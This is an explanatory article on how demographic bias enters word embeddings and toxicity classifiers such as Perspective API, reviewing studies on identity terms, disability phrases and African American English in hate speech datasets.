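Numberbatch is Speer's set of embeddings, which its makers have adjusted since April 2017 to remove some prejudiced associations. Using it cut the F-value by more than two thirds. A gap remained, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 1 percent of the time. Speer did not claim to have solved the problem.

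### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Speer went further and concluded from the accuracy column that there is no trade-off between accuracy and reducing bias: "You can have data that's better *because* it's less racist." The table does show that a developer choosing among these three sets in 2017 could have picked one with both the highest accuracy and the smallest gap, but not that reducing the bias raised the accuracy.

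Numberbatch differs from word2vec and GloVe in much more than its debiasing step. It uses ConceptNet to combine the two, so it has more information than either. ConceptNet's *Word Embeddings* reports that a version that predates the debiasing step already beat word2vec and Facebook's fastText at judging how closely words are related. The extra information could easily explain Numberbatch's better sentiment accuracy.

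The best evidence on debiasing alone comes from ConceptNet's notes on the April 2017 release, which report that it lowered scores on word-relatedness tests by about 1 percent, well within the margin of error. Debiasing therefore did little or no harm to performance, but it probably wasn't what raised sentiment accuracy from 95 to 97.5 percent. Running the sentiment test on Numberbatch with and without debiasing would show its effect directly, but Speer's tutorial doesn't include that comparison.

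The accuracy figure is also poorly suited to detecting a trade-off, because the test words, such as "fidget" and "low-cost", include no names. Changing only the embeddings of names could eliminate the gap between groups without affecting the accuracy.

The F-values have a problem too, because Numberbatch had an advantage on this test that it might not have on another. Its debiasing step weakens the links between ethnic or religious words and positive or negative words, which are the links that this classifier picks up. ConceptNet's build process also uses Speer's name lists as a check on bias.

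A wider comparison, *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020), ranked seven sets of embeddings by four measures of bias and by their performance on standard language tests. Numberbatch came first for performance and first or second overall on every bias measure, which fits Speer's experience. Across all seven sets, however, there was no clear correlation between fairness and performance, though seven are too few to rule out a modest relationship in either direction.

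### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

Two years after Speer's tutorial, Sweeney and Najafian turned the same idea into a general measure in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They argued that WEAT's distances between words do not show how embeddings could cause discrimination, and that WEAT compares only two groups at a time. Their alternative, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), is based on a classifier's predictions and can compare any number of groups.

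The first steps match Speer's, with the same word list and logistic regression. The trained model then gives each identity term, such as "Mexican" or "Scottish", a probability f of being a negative word. Dividing each probability by the total turns them into shares that add up to 1:

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + … + f_t)

If the embeddings treated all t terms alike, every share would be 1/t. RNSB measures how far the real shares are from this even split, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

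RNSB = sum over all terms of p_i × ln(t × p_i)

Suppose three religions get probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15. Their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and RNSB is 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or about 0.20. An even split would give an RNSB of 0.

Because RNSB divides each probability by the total, it depends only on their relative sizes. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give the same RNSB, and a model that called all three religions 95 percent likely to be negative would score 0, the best possible result. So RNSB detects unequal treatment but not hostility towards every group on the list. Its maximum is ln t, so results from lists of different lengths are also hard to compare.

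For terms describing national origin, Sweeney and Najafian found an RNSB of 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with Numberbatch. For religions, the figures were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03. Numberbatch was again the least biased, but GloVe was much more biased than word2vec, whereas Speer had found word2vec slightly more biased. The two tests used different words and formulas, so the ranking of GloVe and word2vec depends on the test.

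Sweeney and Najafian attribute Numberbatch's fairness to its mixture of curated sources. They do not mention the debiasing step, which is at least as likely an explanation because it targets the links between group words and sentiment words that RNSB measures. They also write that they "trust" the labels on the word list to be unbiased, but they did not test this.

A different bias measure can give the opposite result for the same embeddings. In *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) compared words for Christianity, Islam and Judaism in three sets of embeddings. Numberbatch was the least biased by RNSB but the most biased by WEAT, with a WEAT score of 0.77, against 0.68 for GloVe and 0.39 for word2vec. They also had to average RNSB over 20 runs because each newly trained classifier produced a somewhat different score. Researchers still use RNSB, and *Digital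 Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applies it to emoji with different skin tones.

### From single words to labelled posts

RNSB would be most useful to a moderation team if a low score predicted a fair moderation classifier. Katô and Miyao (2024) tested this for hate speech in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They made 45 sets of embeddings with different amounts of bias and used them to train hate speech detectors on labelled tweets. They then compared a version of RNSB with two gaps in the detectors' performance, one between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women, and the other between tweets that a language model classed as white-sounding and those it classed as African American-sounding.

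Even with word lists drawn from the tweets themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. The same measure produced higher correlations, between 0.56 and 0.67, on a task closer to single-word associations, working out whether "he" or "she" refers to a doctor or a secretary. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech differs because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

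The other big difference is that Speer's model was not trained on labelled sentences, so nothing in its training could contradict what the embeddings implied about "Mexican". A moderation classifier learns from labelled posts that mention Mexicans, and those labels can weaken or strengthen the association. The demonstration therefore proves that embedding bias can reach a classifier's output when the training labels carry no information about a group, but it doesn't show how much of that bias remains when they do.

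Negative sentiment is also different from toxicity. "My grandmother died on Tuesday" is sad but acceptable, and a moderation classifier has to learn that distinction from its labels. Speer's program had no threshold either, so it produced no false positives.

When ConceptNet reported Numberbatch's good RNSB result in 2019, Speer warned that one fairer component does not make a whole system fair, and that developers still need to test their finished system. Speer had already responded to the readers who doubted that anyone built classifiers this way by typing similar sentences about names and food into Google's Perspective API, which was built for moderation.

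## Identity words in Google's toxicity classifier

Speer first assumed that Perspective used word2vec and got its biases from it. In April 2018, after hearing from the Perspective team, Speer posted a correction on the ConceptNet blog, saying that Perspective did not literally use word2vec but had learned the same biases anyway. By then the team had published its own explanation, in which it attributed the biases to the labelled examples.

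Jigsaw and Google launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Fortune reported that year that hundreds of publishers were experimenting with it. Engadget, also in 2017, reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87 percent toxic and put "I am a man" among the least toxic phrases (article copied in the AI Incident Database). Jigsaw replied that the tool was a work in progress and that it expected false positives.

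Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool. On a real website where 8 percent of comments are toxic, a comment with a well-calibrated score of 0.87 would therefore have about a 37 percent chance of being toxic, rather than 87 percent. Even 37 percent is far too high for a harmless sentence.

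### What the labelled comments contained

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the team's explanation. The researchers studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave what the researchers called "unreasonably high" scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", so they listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared.

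| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
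| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6 percent of all comments were toxic, as in the paper's test sample. For example, out of 10,000 comments, about 960 would be toxic, and 3 percent of those, or 29, would contain "gay". Since 0.5 percent of all comments, or 50, would contain the word, the other 21 would be acceptable. These estimates are rough for the rarer words.

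The odds that any given comment is toxic are therefore 960 to 9,040, or 0.11. For a comment containing "gay", they are 29 to 21, or 1.4, about 13 times as high. A classifier that treats every word as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 13 whenever "gay" appeared. If the rest of a sentence suggested a 5 percent chance of toxicity, adding "gay" would raise it to about 40 percent. Other words in a long comment can lower the score again, but "I am a gay man" contains hardly any that could.

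Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which processes short runs of words together. It could in principle learn that "gay" is harmless in some phrases and part of an insult in others. They argue that the training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the network to learn this, so it relied on the word alone.

In this account, the labels were right. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had audited the labels before users found the problem, and that a second audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender really were toxic. The second audit's finding doesn't fit the Wikipedia counts, where most comments containing "black" or "muslim" were acceptable, though Perspective may also have been trained on other data. Outsiders can't easily check whether the labels were right, and Conversation AI, the research project behind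 Perspective, acknowledges that it typically knows little about the people who label its comments.

### Template sentences and equality differences

To test single words, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences and put each identity term into every one, producing about 77,000 examples. Half were acceptable, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]". The sentences for "gay" and "Canadian" differ only in the term, so any difference in error rates must come from it.

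They summarised the differences in two numbers:

False positive equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FPR − FPR_t|

False negative equality difference = sum over all terms t of |FNR − FNR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPR_t is the rate on sentences containing term t. FNR and FNR_t are the corresponding false negative rates. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 15 percent and three terms have rates of 30, 10 and 5 percent. Their absolute differences from the overall rate are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. A classifier that wrongly flagged 90 percent of acceptable sentences for every term would get a perfect 0, so the measure has to be read alongside overall accuracy.

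### Adding acceptable examples

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added acceptable text containing the over-represented terms until the share of toxic examples for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the added text from Wikipedia articles and assumed that it was acceptable. They had 1,000 passages labelled to check this assumption, and 99.5 percent were acceptable.

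They added 4,620 passages, which enlarged the training data by less than 4 percent. By the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 of them. They also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times.

| Version | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
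|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random text added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balancing text added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The balancing text reduced the false positive differences by 29 percent, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The equality differences are probably sums over all ten training runs, since they look too large for a single run, in which 51 terms can't differ by more than 51 in total. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the balancing text was added and 10 points after.

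All three versions had the same network design, and the control rules out the amount of extra text as the explanation. The lopsided examples therefore caused about a third of the bias. The experiment doesn't explain the rest, and because it did not vary the word embeddings, it can't show how much they contributed.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in the scores from unfairness in how they are used. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to talk about being gay there. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner, while other commenters wait longer.

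### Why the team replaced its own measure

Equality differences depend on a threshold, which varies between websites. AUC doesn't require one, but it can miss bias when researchers calculate it for one group at a time. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment about gay people. It still ranks the toxic ones above the acceptable ones within that group, so the group's AUC stays high. The bias appears only when researchers compare these comments with others. Dixon and colleagues therefore introduced "pinned AUC", which mixes comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and calculates AUC on the mixture.

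In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, the same team (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that this measure was unreliable. They deleted half of the acceptable template sentences containing "gay" without changing the classifier. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made the classifier look less biased.

This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and acceptable comments. One is within the group, one is within the wider dataset, and two are between the group and the wider dataset. The classifier did badly on only one, which compares acceptable sentences about gay people with toxic sentences from the wider dataset. That comparison has a quarter of the weight when the test set is balanced, but only about 17 percent after the deletion. In real data, the balance of toxic and acceptable comments differs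 from group to group, so pinned AUC would partly measure that balance.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) instead reports the comparisons separately. The one that exposes false positives is BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative"), the chance that a toxic comment not about the group scores higher than an acceptable comment about it. The paper compares Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which used the balancing remedy.

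| Term in template sentences | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

With the first model, an acceptable sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. The sixth model did much better, but bias remained on a second measure in the paper, the negative average equality gap. This measure compares acceptable sentences only with each other, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means no difference. For "gay", it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so an acceptable sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than other acceptable sentences about 97 percent of the time. The remedy had mostly lowered these sentences' scores below those of toxic sentences, but not to the level of other acceptable sentences.

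The same measure gives weak evidence that embeddings played a part. The first model gave raised scores to acceptable sentences containing "bisexual" and "heterosexual", with gaps of 0.35 and 0.37. Neither word was over-represented in the toxic Wikipedia comments, so their counts can't explain the gaps. The model may have learned from the labels to associate "gay" and "homosexual" with toxicity, and similar embeddings may have extended that association to "bisexual" and "heterosexual". But only about 40 of the Wikipedia comments contained each of those two words, so the model had little data on them and the gaps could have other causes.

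### Do template sentences resemble real posts?

People rarely write "I am a gay person, ask me anything", so a classifier could do well on such sentences but badly on real arguments. Borkan and colleagues accepted this objection and tested the two models on 1.8 million comments from online forums. People labelled all the comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the groups they mentioned. Labelling by people picks up phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. About 8 percent of all comments were labelled toxic, compared with 28 percent of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

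Both models showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates, but the worst-affected terms in the templates matched the worst-affected groups in the comments.

The sixth model clearly improved on comments of under 100 characters, where the team had added most of its balancing text, but only slightly on the full set. Even on short comments, scores did not improve for some groups, such as Black and Asian people, for whom the team had added no text. Scores improved only where the team had added examples, which supports the team's explanation more strongly than the overall drop in bias does.

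Real comments about some groups may be harder to judge than comments about others. Templates avoid this problem, so it is best to use both kinds of test.

### Mentions of disability

For *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with phrases such as "a deaf person", and recorded how much Perspective's toxicity score changed. They used 56 phrases, sorted by whether American guidelines recommend them.

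Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and the others, which include "a cripple", by 0.057. Among the recommended ones, phrases about blindness had the largest effect, at 0.04, and "a person with cerebral palsy" lowered the score by 0.02. The paper's short examples look far worse:

| Sentence | Perspective score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
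| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

A recommended phrase for mental illness raised the toxicity score of an ordinary Reddit sentence by only 0.02 on average. Very short sentences like these, which also made headlines in 2017, are close to the worst case. Scores can still rise much more than the average in a few sentences, and people with disabilities are more likely than others to write the kind of sentence in the table.

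Hutchinson and colleagues looked for the cause of the bias in forum comments released by Jigsaw. Labellers had marked 21 percent of the 4,889 comments mentioning mental illness as toxic, and those comments were unusually likely to discuss homelessness, guns and drugs. The researchers also tested BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on sentences such as "a deaf person is", which they had it complete. Its completions were negative 28 percent of the time for phrases about deafness, compared with 18 percent for "a person without a disability", which is consistent with pretraining contributing to the bias.

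The details fit less well with the idea that pretraining is the main source of the bias. BERT's completions were most often negative for people with limited mobility, in 35 percent of cases, but mentioning them did not raise Perspective's scores. For mental illness, 19 percent of completions were negative, barely more than the baseline. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the paper does not establish that the Perspective model it tested was built on BERT.

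### Perspective's scores in recent audits

In an audit published in 2025, Hartmann and colleagues queried Perspective and four rival services between March and August 2024, partly with Dixon's templates. They compared pairs of sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". All five services gave higher scores to the sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The gap averaged 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+".

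Perspective nevertheless did better than its rivals at handling neutral mentions of a group. In a sample the auditors read, such mentions made up 6 percent of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15 to 27 percent for the other services. Slurs and swear words used without hate made up 23 percent of Perspective's. But "gay" still contributed more than any other word to its false positives on HateXplain, a collection of short posts. Perspective wrongly flagged 42 percent of the acceptable posts in that collection, compared with 3 percent of the longer forum comments in Jigsaw's own dataset. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that Perspective also tends to give African American English toxicity scores that are too high.

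Many of the gaps in scores would not lead to a comment's removal. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported a score of 32 percent for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3 percent for the same sentence with "French man". Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most of Perspective's customers set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Both comments would pass at those thresholds, but the 87 percent score that Engadget reported would exceed all but the highest of them.

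Each of these scores describes the model only as it was when tested, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers or full notes on what had changed. According to the 2026 review, when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, the number that Perspective counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. Without full notes, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in scores for identity terms since 2017 came from balanced examples and how much from newer language models, which Jigsaw also credits with reducing bias.

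Researchers will soon be unable to test Google's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on December 31, 2026, and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. As of early December, existing users still have access, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have saved the classifier's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers will be able to compare these scores with those of later classifiers, but not to test new sentences.

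Jigsaw's labelled comments will outlast the service. Other researchers have reused the Wikipedia set to test whether bias from pretraining persists after fine-tuning. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on the data Jigsaw released for three public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups".

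## African American English in hate speech datasets

A classifier can also penalise a post for its author's dialect, even if the post names no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent toxic, although "his ass" can simply mean "him" in African American English (AAE).

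AAE has its own grammar and vocabulary. Dees (2025) explains in *Language, Identity, and Bias* that "I be eating" means the speaker eats regularly, and "I been ate" means the speaker ate a long time ago. Many Black Americans use AAE only in some settings or not at all, and some people who use it are not Black.

Dialect is a better test of bias against authors than identity terms are, because it gives a clue to who wrote a post and not only to whom the post mentions. According to Google, the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were labeled correctly but were an unrepresentative sample. By contrast, two studies from 2019 suggest that people who label tweets often mislabel harmless African American English as offensive, and that classifiers learn to do the same.

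### Estimating dialect from a tweet

Twitter accounts rarely state their owner's race, so both studies inferred dialect with a program that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets with location data to US census figures on race and ethnicity in the neighbourhoods they came from. The program learned which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a new tweet's wording fits each group. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if it scores above 0.8 for the Black group, and as "white-aligned" if it scores above 0.8 for the white group.

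The program does not use race as an input, and a short tweet gives it few words to score. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) includes a sample of its output in which "Smh" ("shaking my head") scores 0.90 for AAE on its own. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the program's AAE score and being African American among Twitter users who had reported their race in a survey.

### How the labels vary with dialect

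Sap and colleagues compared these AAE scores with the labels in two popular datasets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Founta and colleagues built the second in 2018 by taking a random sample of tweets and adding negative tweets that contained Hatebase terms. Paid online workers labelled both. An appendix covers a third dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, which is much weaker evidence because one user wrote 99 percent of its racist tweets and two users wrote 70 percent of its sexist ones.

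| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta 2018 | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |
| Waseem and Hovy 2016 | Sexism | 3,430 | 0.168 |
| | Racism | 1,976 | −0.117 |
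| | Neither | 11,501 | −0.064 |

A correlation of 0.42 is moderate and means dialect accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the "offensive" label. The hate speech label in the same dataset is almost uncorrelated with AAE, so the workers mostly treated AAE tweets as rude rather than hateful.

To test whether any single word explained the correlations between African American English and the datasets' labels, Sap and colleagues recalculated them many times, each time leaving out all tweets that contained one particular word. Nearly all of the results held. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, whose correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", a form that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

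### False positives in the trained classifiers

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset, starting from GloVe embeddings. The network trained on the Davidson data labelled 46.3 percent of "non-offensive" AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of white-aligned ones. The network trained on the Founta data labelled 26.0 percent of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of white-aligned ones.

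In these widely quoted figures, "non-offensive" appears to cover every tweet without the "offensive" label, including those labelled as hate speech. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, counted the labels in the same data, using a looser cut-off of 0.6 for AAE. Workers had labelled 98 percent of the AAE tweets as offensive or hateful, including 4 percent as hateful. That leaves 2 percent as acceptable, so most of the "non-offensive" AAE tweets may have been hate speech that the network put in the milder "offensive" category.

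Halevy and colleagues provide a cleaner measure because they merged all the abusive categories into one. They fine-tuned BERT on four combined datasets, and the model wrongly flagged 30 percent of acceptable AAE tweets, compared with 4.6 percent of acceptable tweets in standard English. The test set had only about 35 acceptable AAE tweets, so the 30 percent figure is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

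Sap and colleagues also ran their networks on two large collections of ordinary tweets. The first included dialect estimates, and the second came from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race. The table gives the average probability that each network assigned to the "offensive" or "abusive" label.

| Network trained on | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Black authors | White authors |
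|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 (offensive) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta 2018 (abusive) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The flagging rates differ by a factor of about two for dialect and 1.5 for race. A smaller gap for race would be expected if the networks respond to dialect, since many Black authors often write in standard English. However, nobody had labelled these tweets, so the figures show how often the networks flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and noted that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

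### Telling labellers about the dialect

To test whether missing context affects the labels, Sap and colleagues had online workers relabel 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told that the author was probably Black. Five workers in each group judged every tweet.

| Share of answers calling an AAE tweet offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
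|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. The tweets were the same in each condition, so the difference must come from what the workers read alongside them. This is the most direct evidence that a label depends partly on whether the labeller knows who is speaking. Sap told Fortune that the original labellers "just didn't know the context" (Vanian, 2019, *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*).

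Besides identifying the tweets' dialect, though, the instructions told workers that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, so some workers may simply have followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the paper acknowledges. Three quarters of the workers were white. The extra information changed only a minority of answers, and almost a third of the answers still called the AAE tweets offensive to someone, perhaps rightly in many cases.

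### Five datasets and no pretrained embeddings

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested five datasets, including the one Davidson had helped to create, by training a logistic regression model on each. The model gives a weight to every common word and every run of two or three words, and learns those weights only from the labelled tweets. They left out pretrained embeddings to avoid adding bias from them.

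They then ran the models on tweets by people whose language averaged at least 80 percent Black-aligned or 80 percent white-aligned according to Blodgett's program. The first group had 1.1 million tweets and the second had 14.5 million. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each model put in each category. The table leaves out spam and two very rare categories.

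| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
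| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Davidson's own dataset produced the largest gaps. Feminist and anti-racism activists served as expert labellers for the Waseem 2016 data, but the model trained on it still predicted sexism twice as often in Black-aligned tweets.

These models used no pretrained embeddings and so had no access to word associations from general text, which means the labelled examples alone can produce a twofold gap between dialects. Pretraining might still widen the gap, but Halevy and colleagues' figures show little sign of this. In their combined dataset, workers had labelled AAE tweets as toxic 2.6 times as often as tweets in standard English. A model with no pretraining flagged AAE tweets 2.9 times as often, one using GloVe embeddings 2.8 times and BERT 2.9 times, so all three mostly reproduced the gap in the labels. However, the test tweets came from the same datasets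 as the training tweets, and pretraining could matter more on unfamiliar text.

### From labels to surface markers

The bias probably builds up in stages. A search for Hatebase terms collects AAE tweets that contain reclaimed slurs or casual swearing, but few other AAE tweets. Labellers who see each tweet without its author or conversation mark most of these AAE tweets as offensive. The classifier then learns to associate the words in them, including words that are merely typical of the dialect, with the offensive label.

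In the Founta dataset, by Halevy and colleagues' count, workers labelled 84 percent of the AAE tweets and 26 percent of the standard English ones as toxic. The odds of a toxic label were therefore about 15 times as high for AAE (84 to 16, or 5.3) as for standard English (26 to 74, or 0.35). The word "gay" raised the odds by about as much in the Wikipedia comments. A word such as "finna" ("about to") could become associated with toxic labels just because it marks a tweet as AAE. The strength of that association depends on whether the swear words in the same tweets already account for the labels.

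To separate the effect of particular words from that of other features of the language, Davidson and colleagues repeated their test on sets of tweets that all contained the same word. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, most of the gaps shrank and two reversed. The model trained on Davidson's data predicted hate speech for 58 percent of the Black-aligned tweets and 65 percent of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "b*tch", the model trained on Founta's data predicted hate speech for 7.4 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7 percent of white-aligned ones, a wider gap than before. So the n-word explains part of the difference, and other features of the language explain some of the rest.

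*Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) found that swear words affect how classifiers treat AAE. A replication, *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Bose, Pandey and Fund), broadly confirmed this, although the size of the effect depended on which words replaced the swear words.

Nonstandard spelling can raise toxicity scores even without swearing. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24 and Detoxify's from 0.03 to 0.76. A version of Detoxify trained to be less biased went from 0.02 to 0.53. This one example is weak evidence, since a classifier might mistake "fuhgit" for a disguised swear word. But Resende and colleagues also found across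 several datasets that texts with more AAE expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores, even when they controlled for grammar and general vocabulary.

### Do the labellers' attitudes matter?

Labellers with more prejudiced views might be more likely to misread AAE. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two groups of American online workers. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were racist towards Black people, five were in AAE without swearing, and five contained swearing but no AAE or anti-Black racism. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary labelling project.

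The more strongly people agreed with statements on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the racist posts, with a correlation of −0.51. A dataset that relies on labellers who hold these beliefs would teach a classifier to miss abuse of Black people, which is target bias.

For AAE, the effects were much smaller. In the first study, no attitude was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating the posts as *racist*, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in those ratings. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain swearing, conservative and traditionalist workers rated them as somewhat more offensive. Conservatives were also more likely to rate posts as racist if they contained the "-a" form of the n-word.

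Black and white workers did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which surprised the researchers. Only 13 percent of the workers in the first study were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that white labellers misread AAE and Black labellers would not. It also suggests that hiring more Black labellers, without asking whether they use AAE or giving them context, may do little to correct the labels.

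In a small comparison that Sap and colleagues call a pilot, Perspective's scores for AAE posts matched the racism ratings of people who believe in one "correct" way of using English more closely than those of people who do not. The scores also matched white workers' ratings slightly more closely than Black workers', but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Are the differences really errors?

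A higher flagging rate is unfair only if the extra flags are wrong. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a real difference in how often the two groups of tweets contain abuse. The comparison may also be circular, because Blodgett's program estimates dialect from words, and some of the words that raise a tweet's AAE score also lead labellers to call it offensive.

Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.31 with African American English in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Much of the correlation in the labelled data may therefore come from the keyword search used to build the datasets rather than from prejudiced labellers, though a classifier trained on the data would learn the association either way.

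Other evidence suggests that many of the flags are wrong. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The model that Davidson and colleagues trained on Founta's data classified 17.8 percent of Black-aligned tweets as abusive. Differences between groups would have to be enormous to justify that rate, so a large share of those tweets must be false positives. Halevy and colleagues also read 17 AAE tweets on which their classifier disagreed with the labels, and judged six of the labels wrong. One of the six tweets was a joke about living in the ghetto on cottage cheese and barbecue sauce, which workers had marked as toxic.

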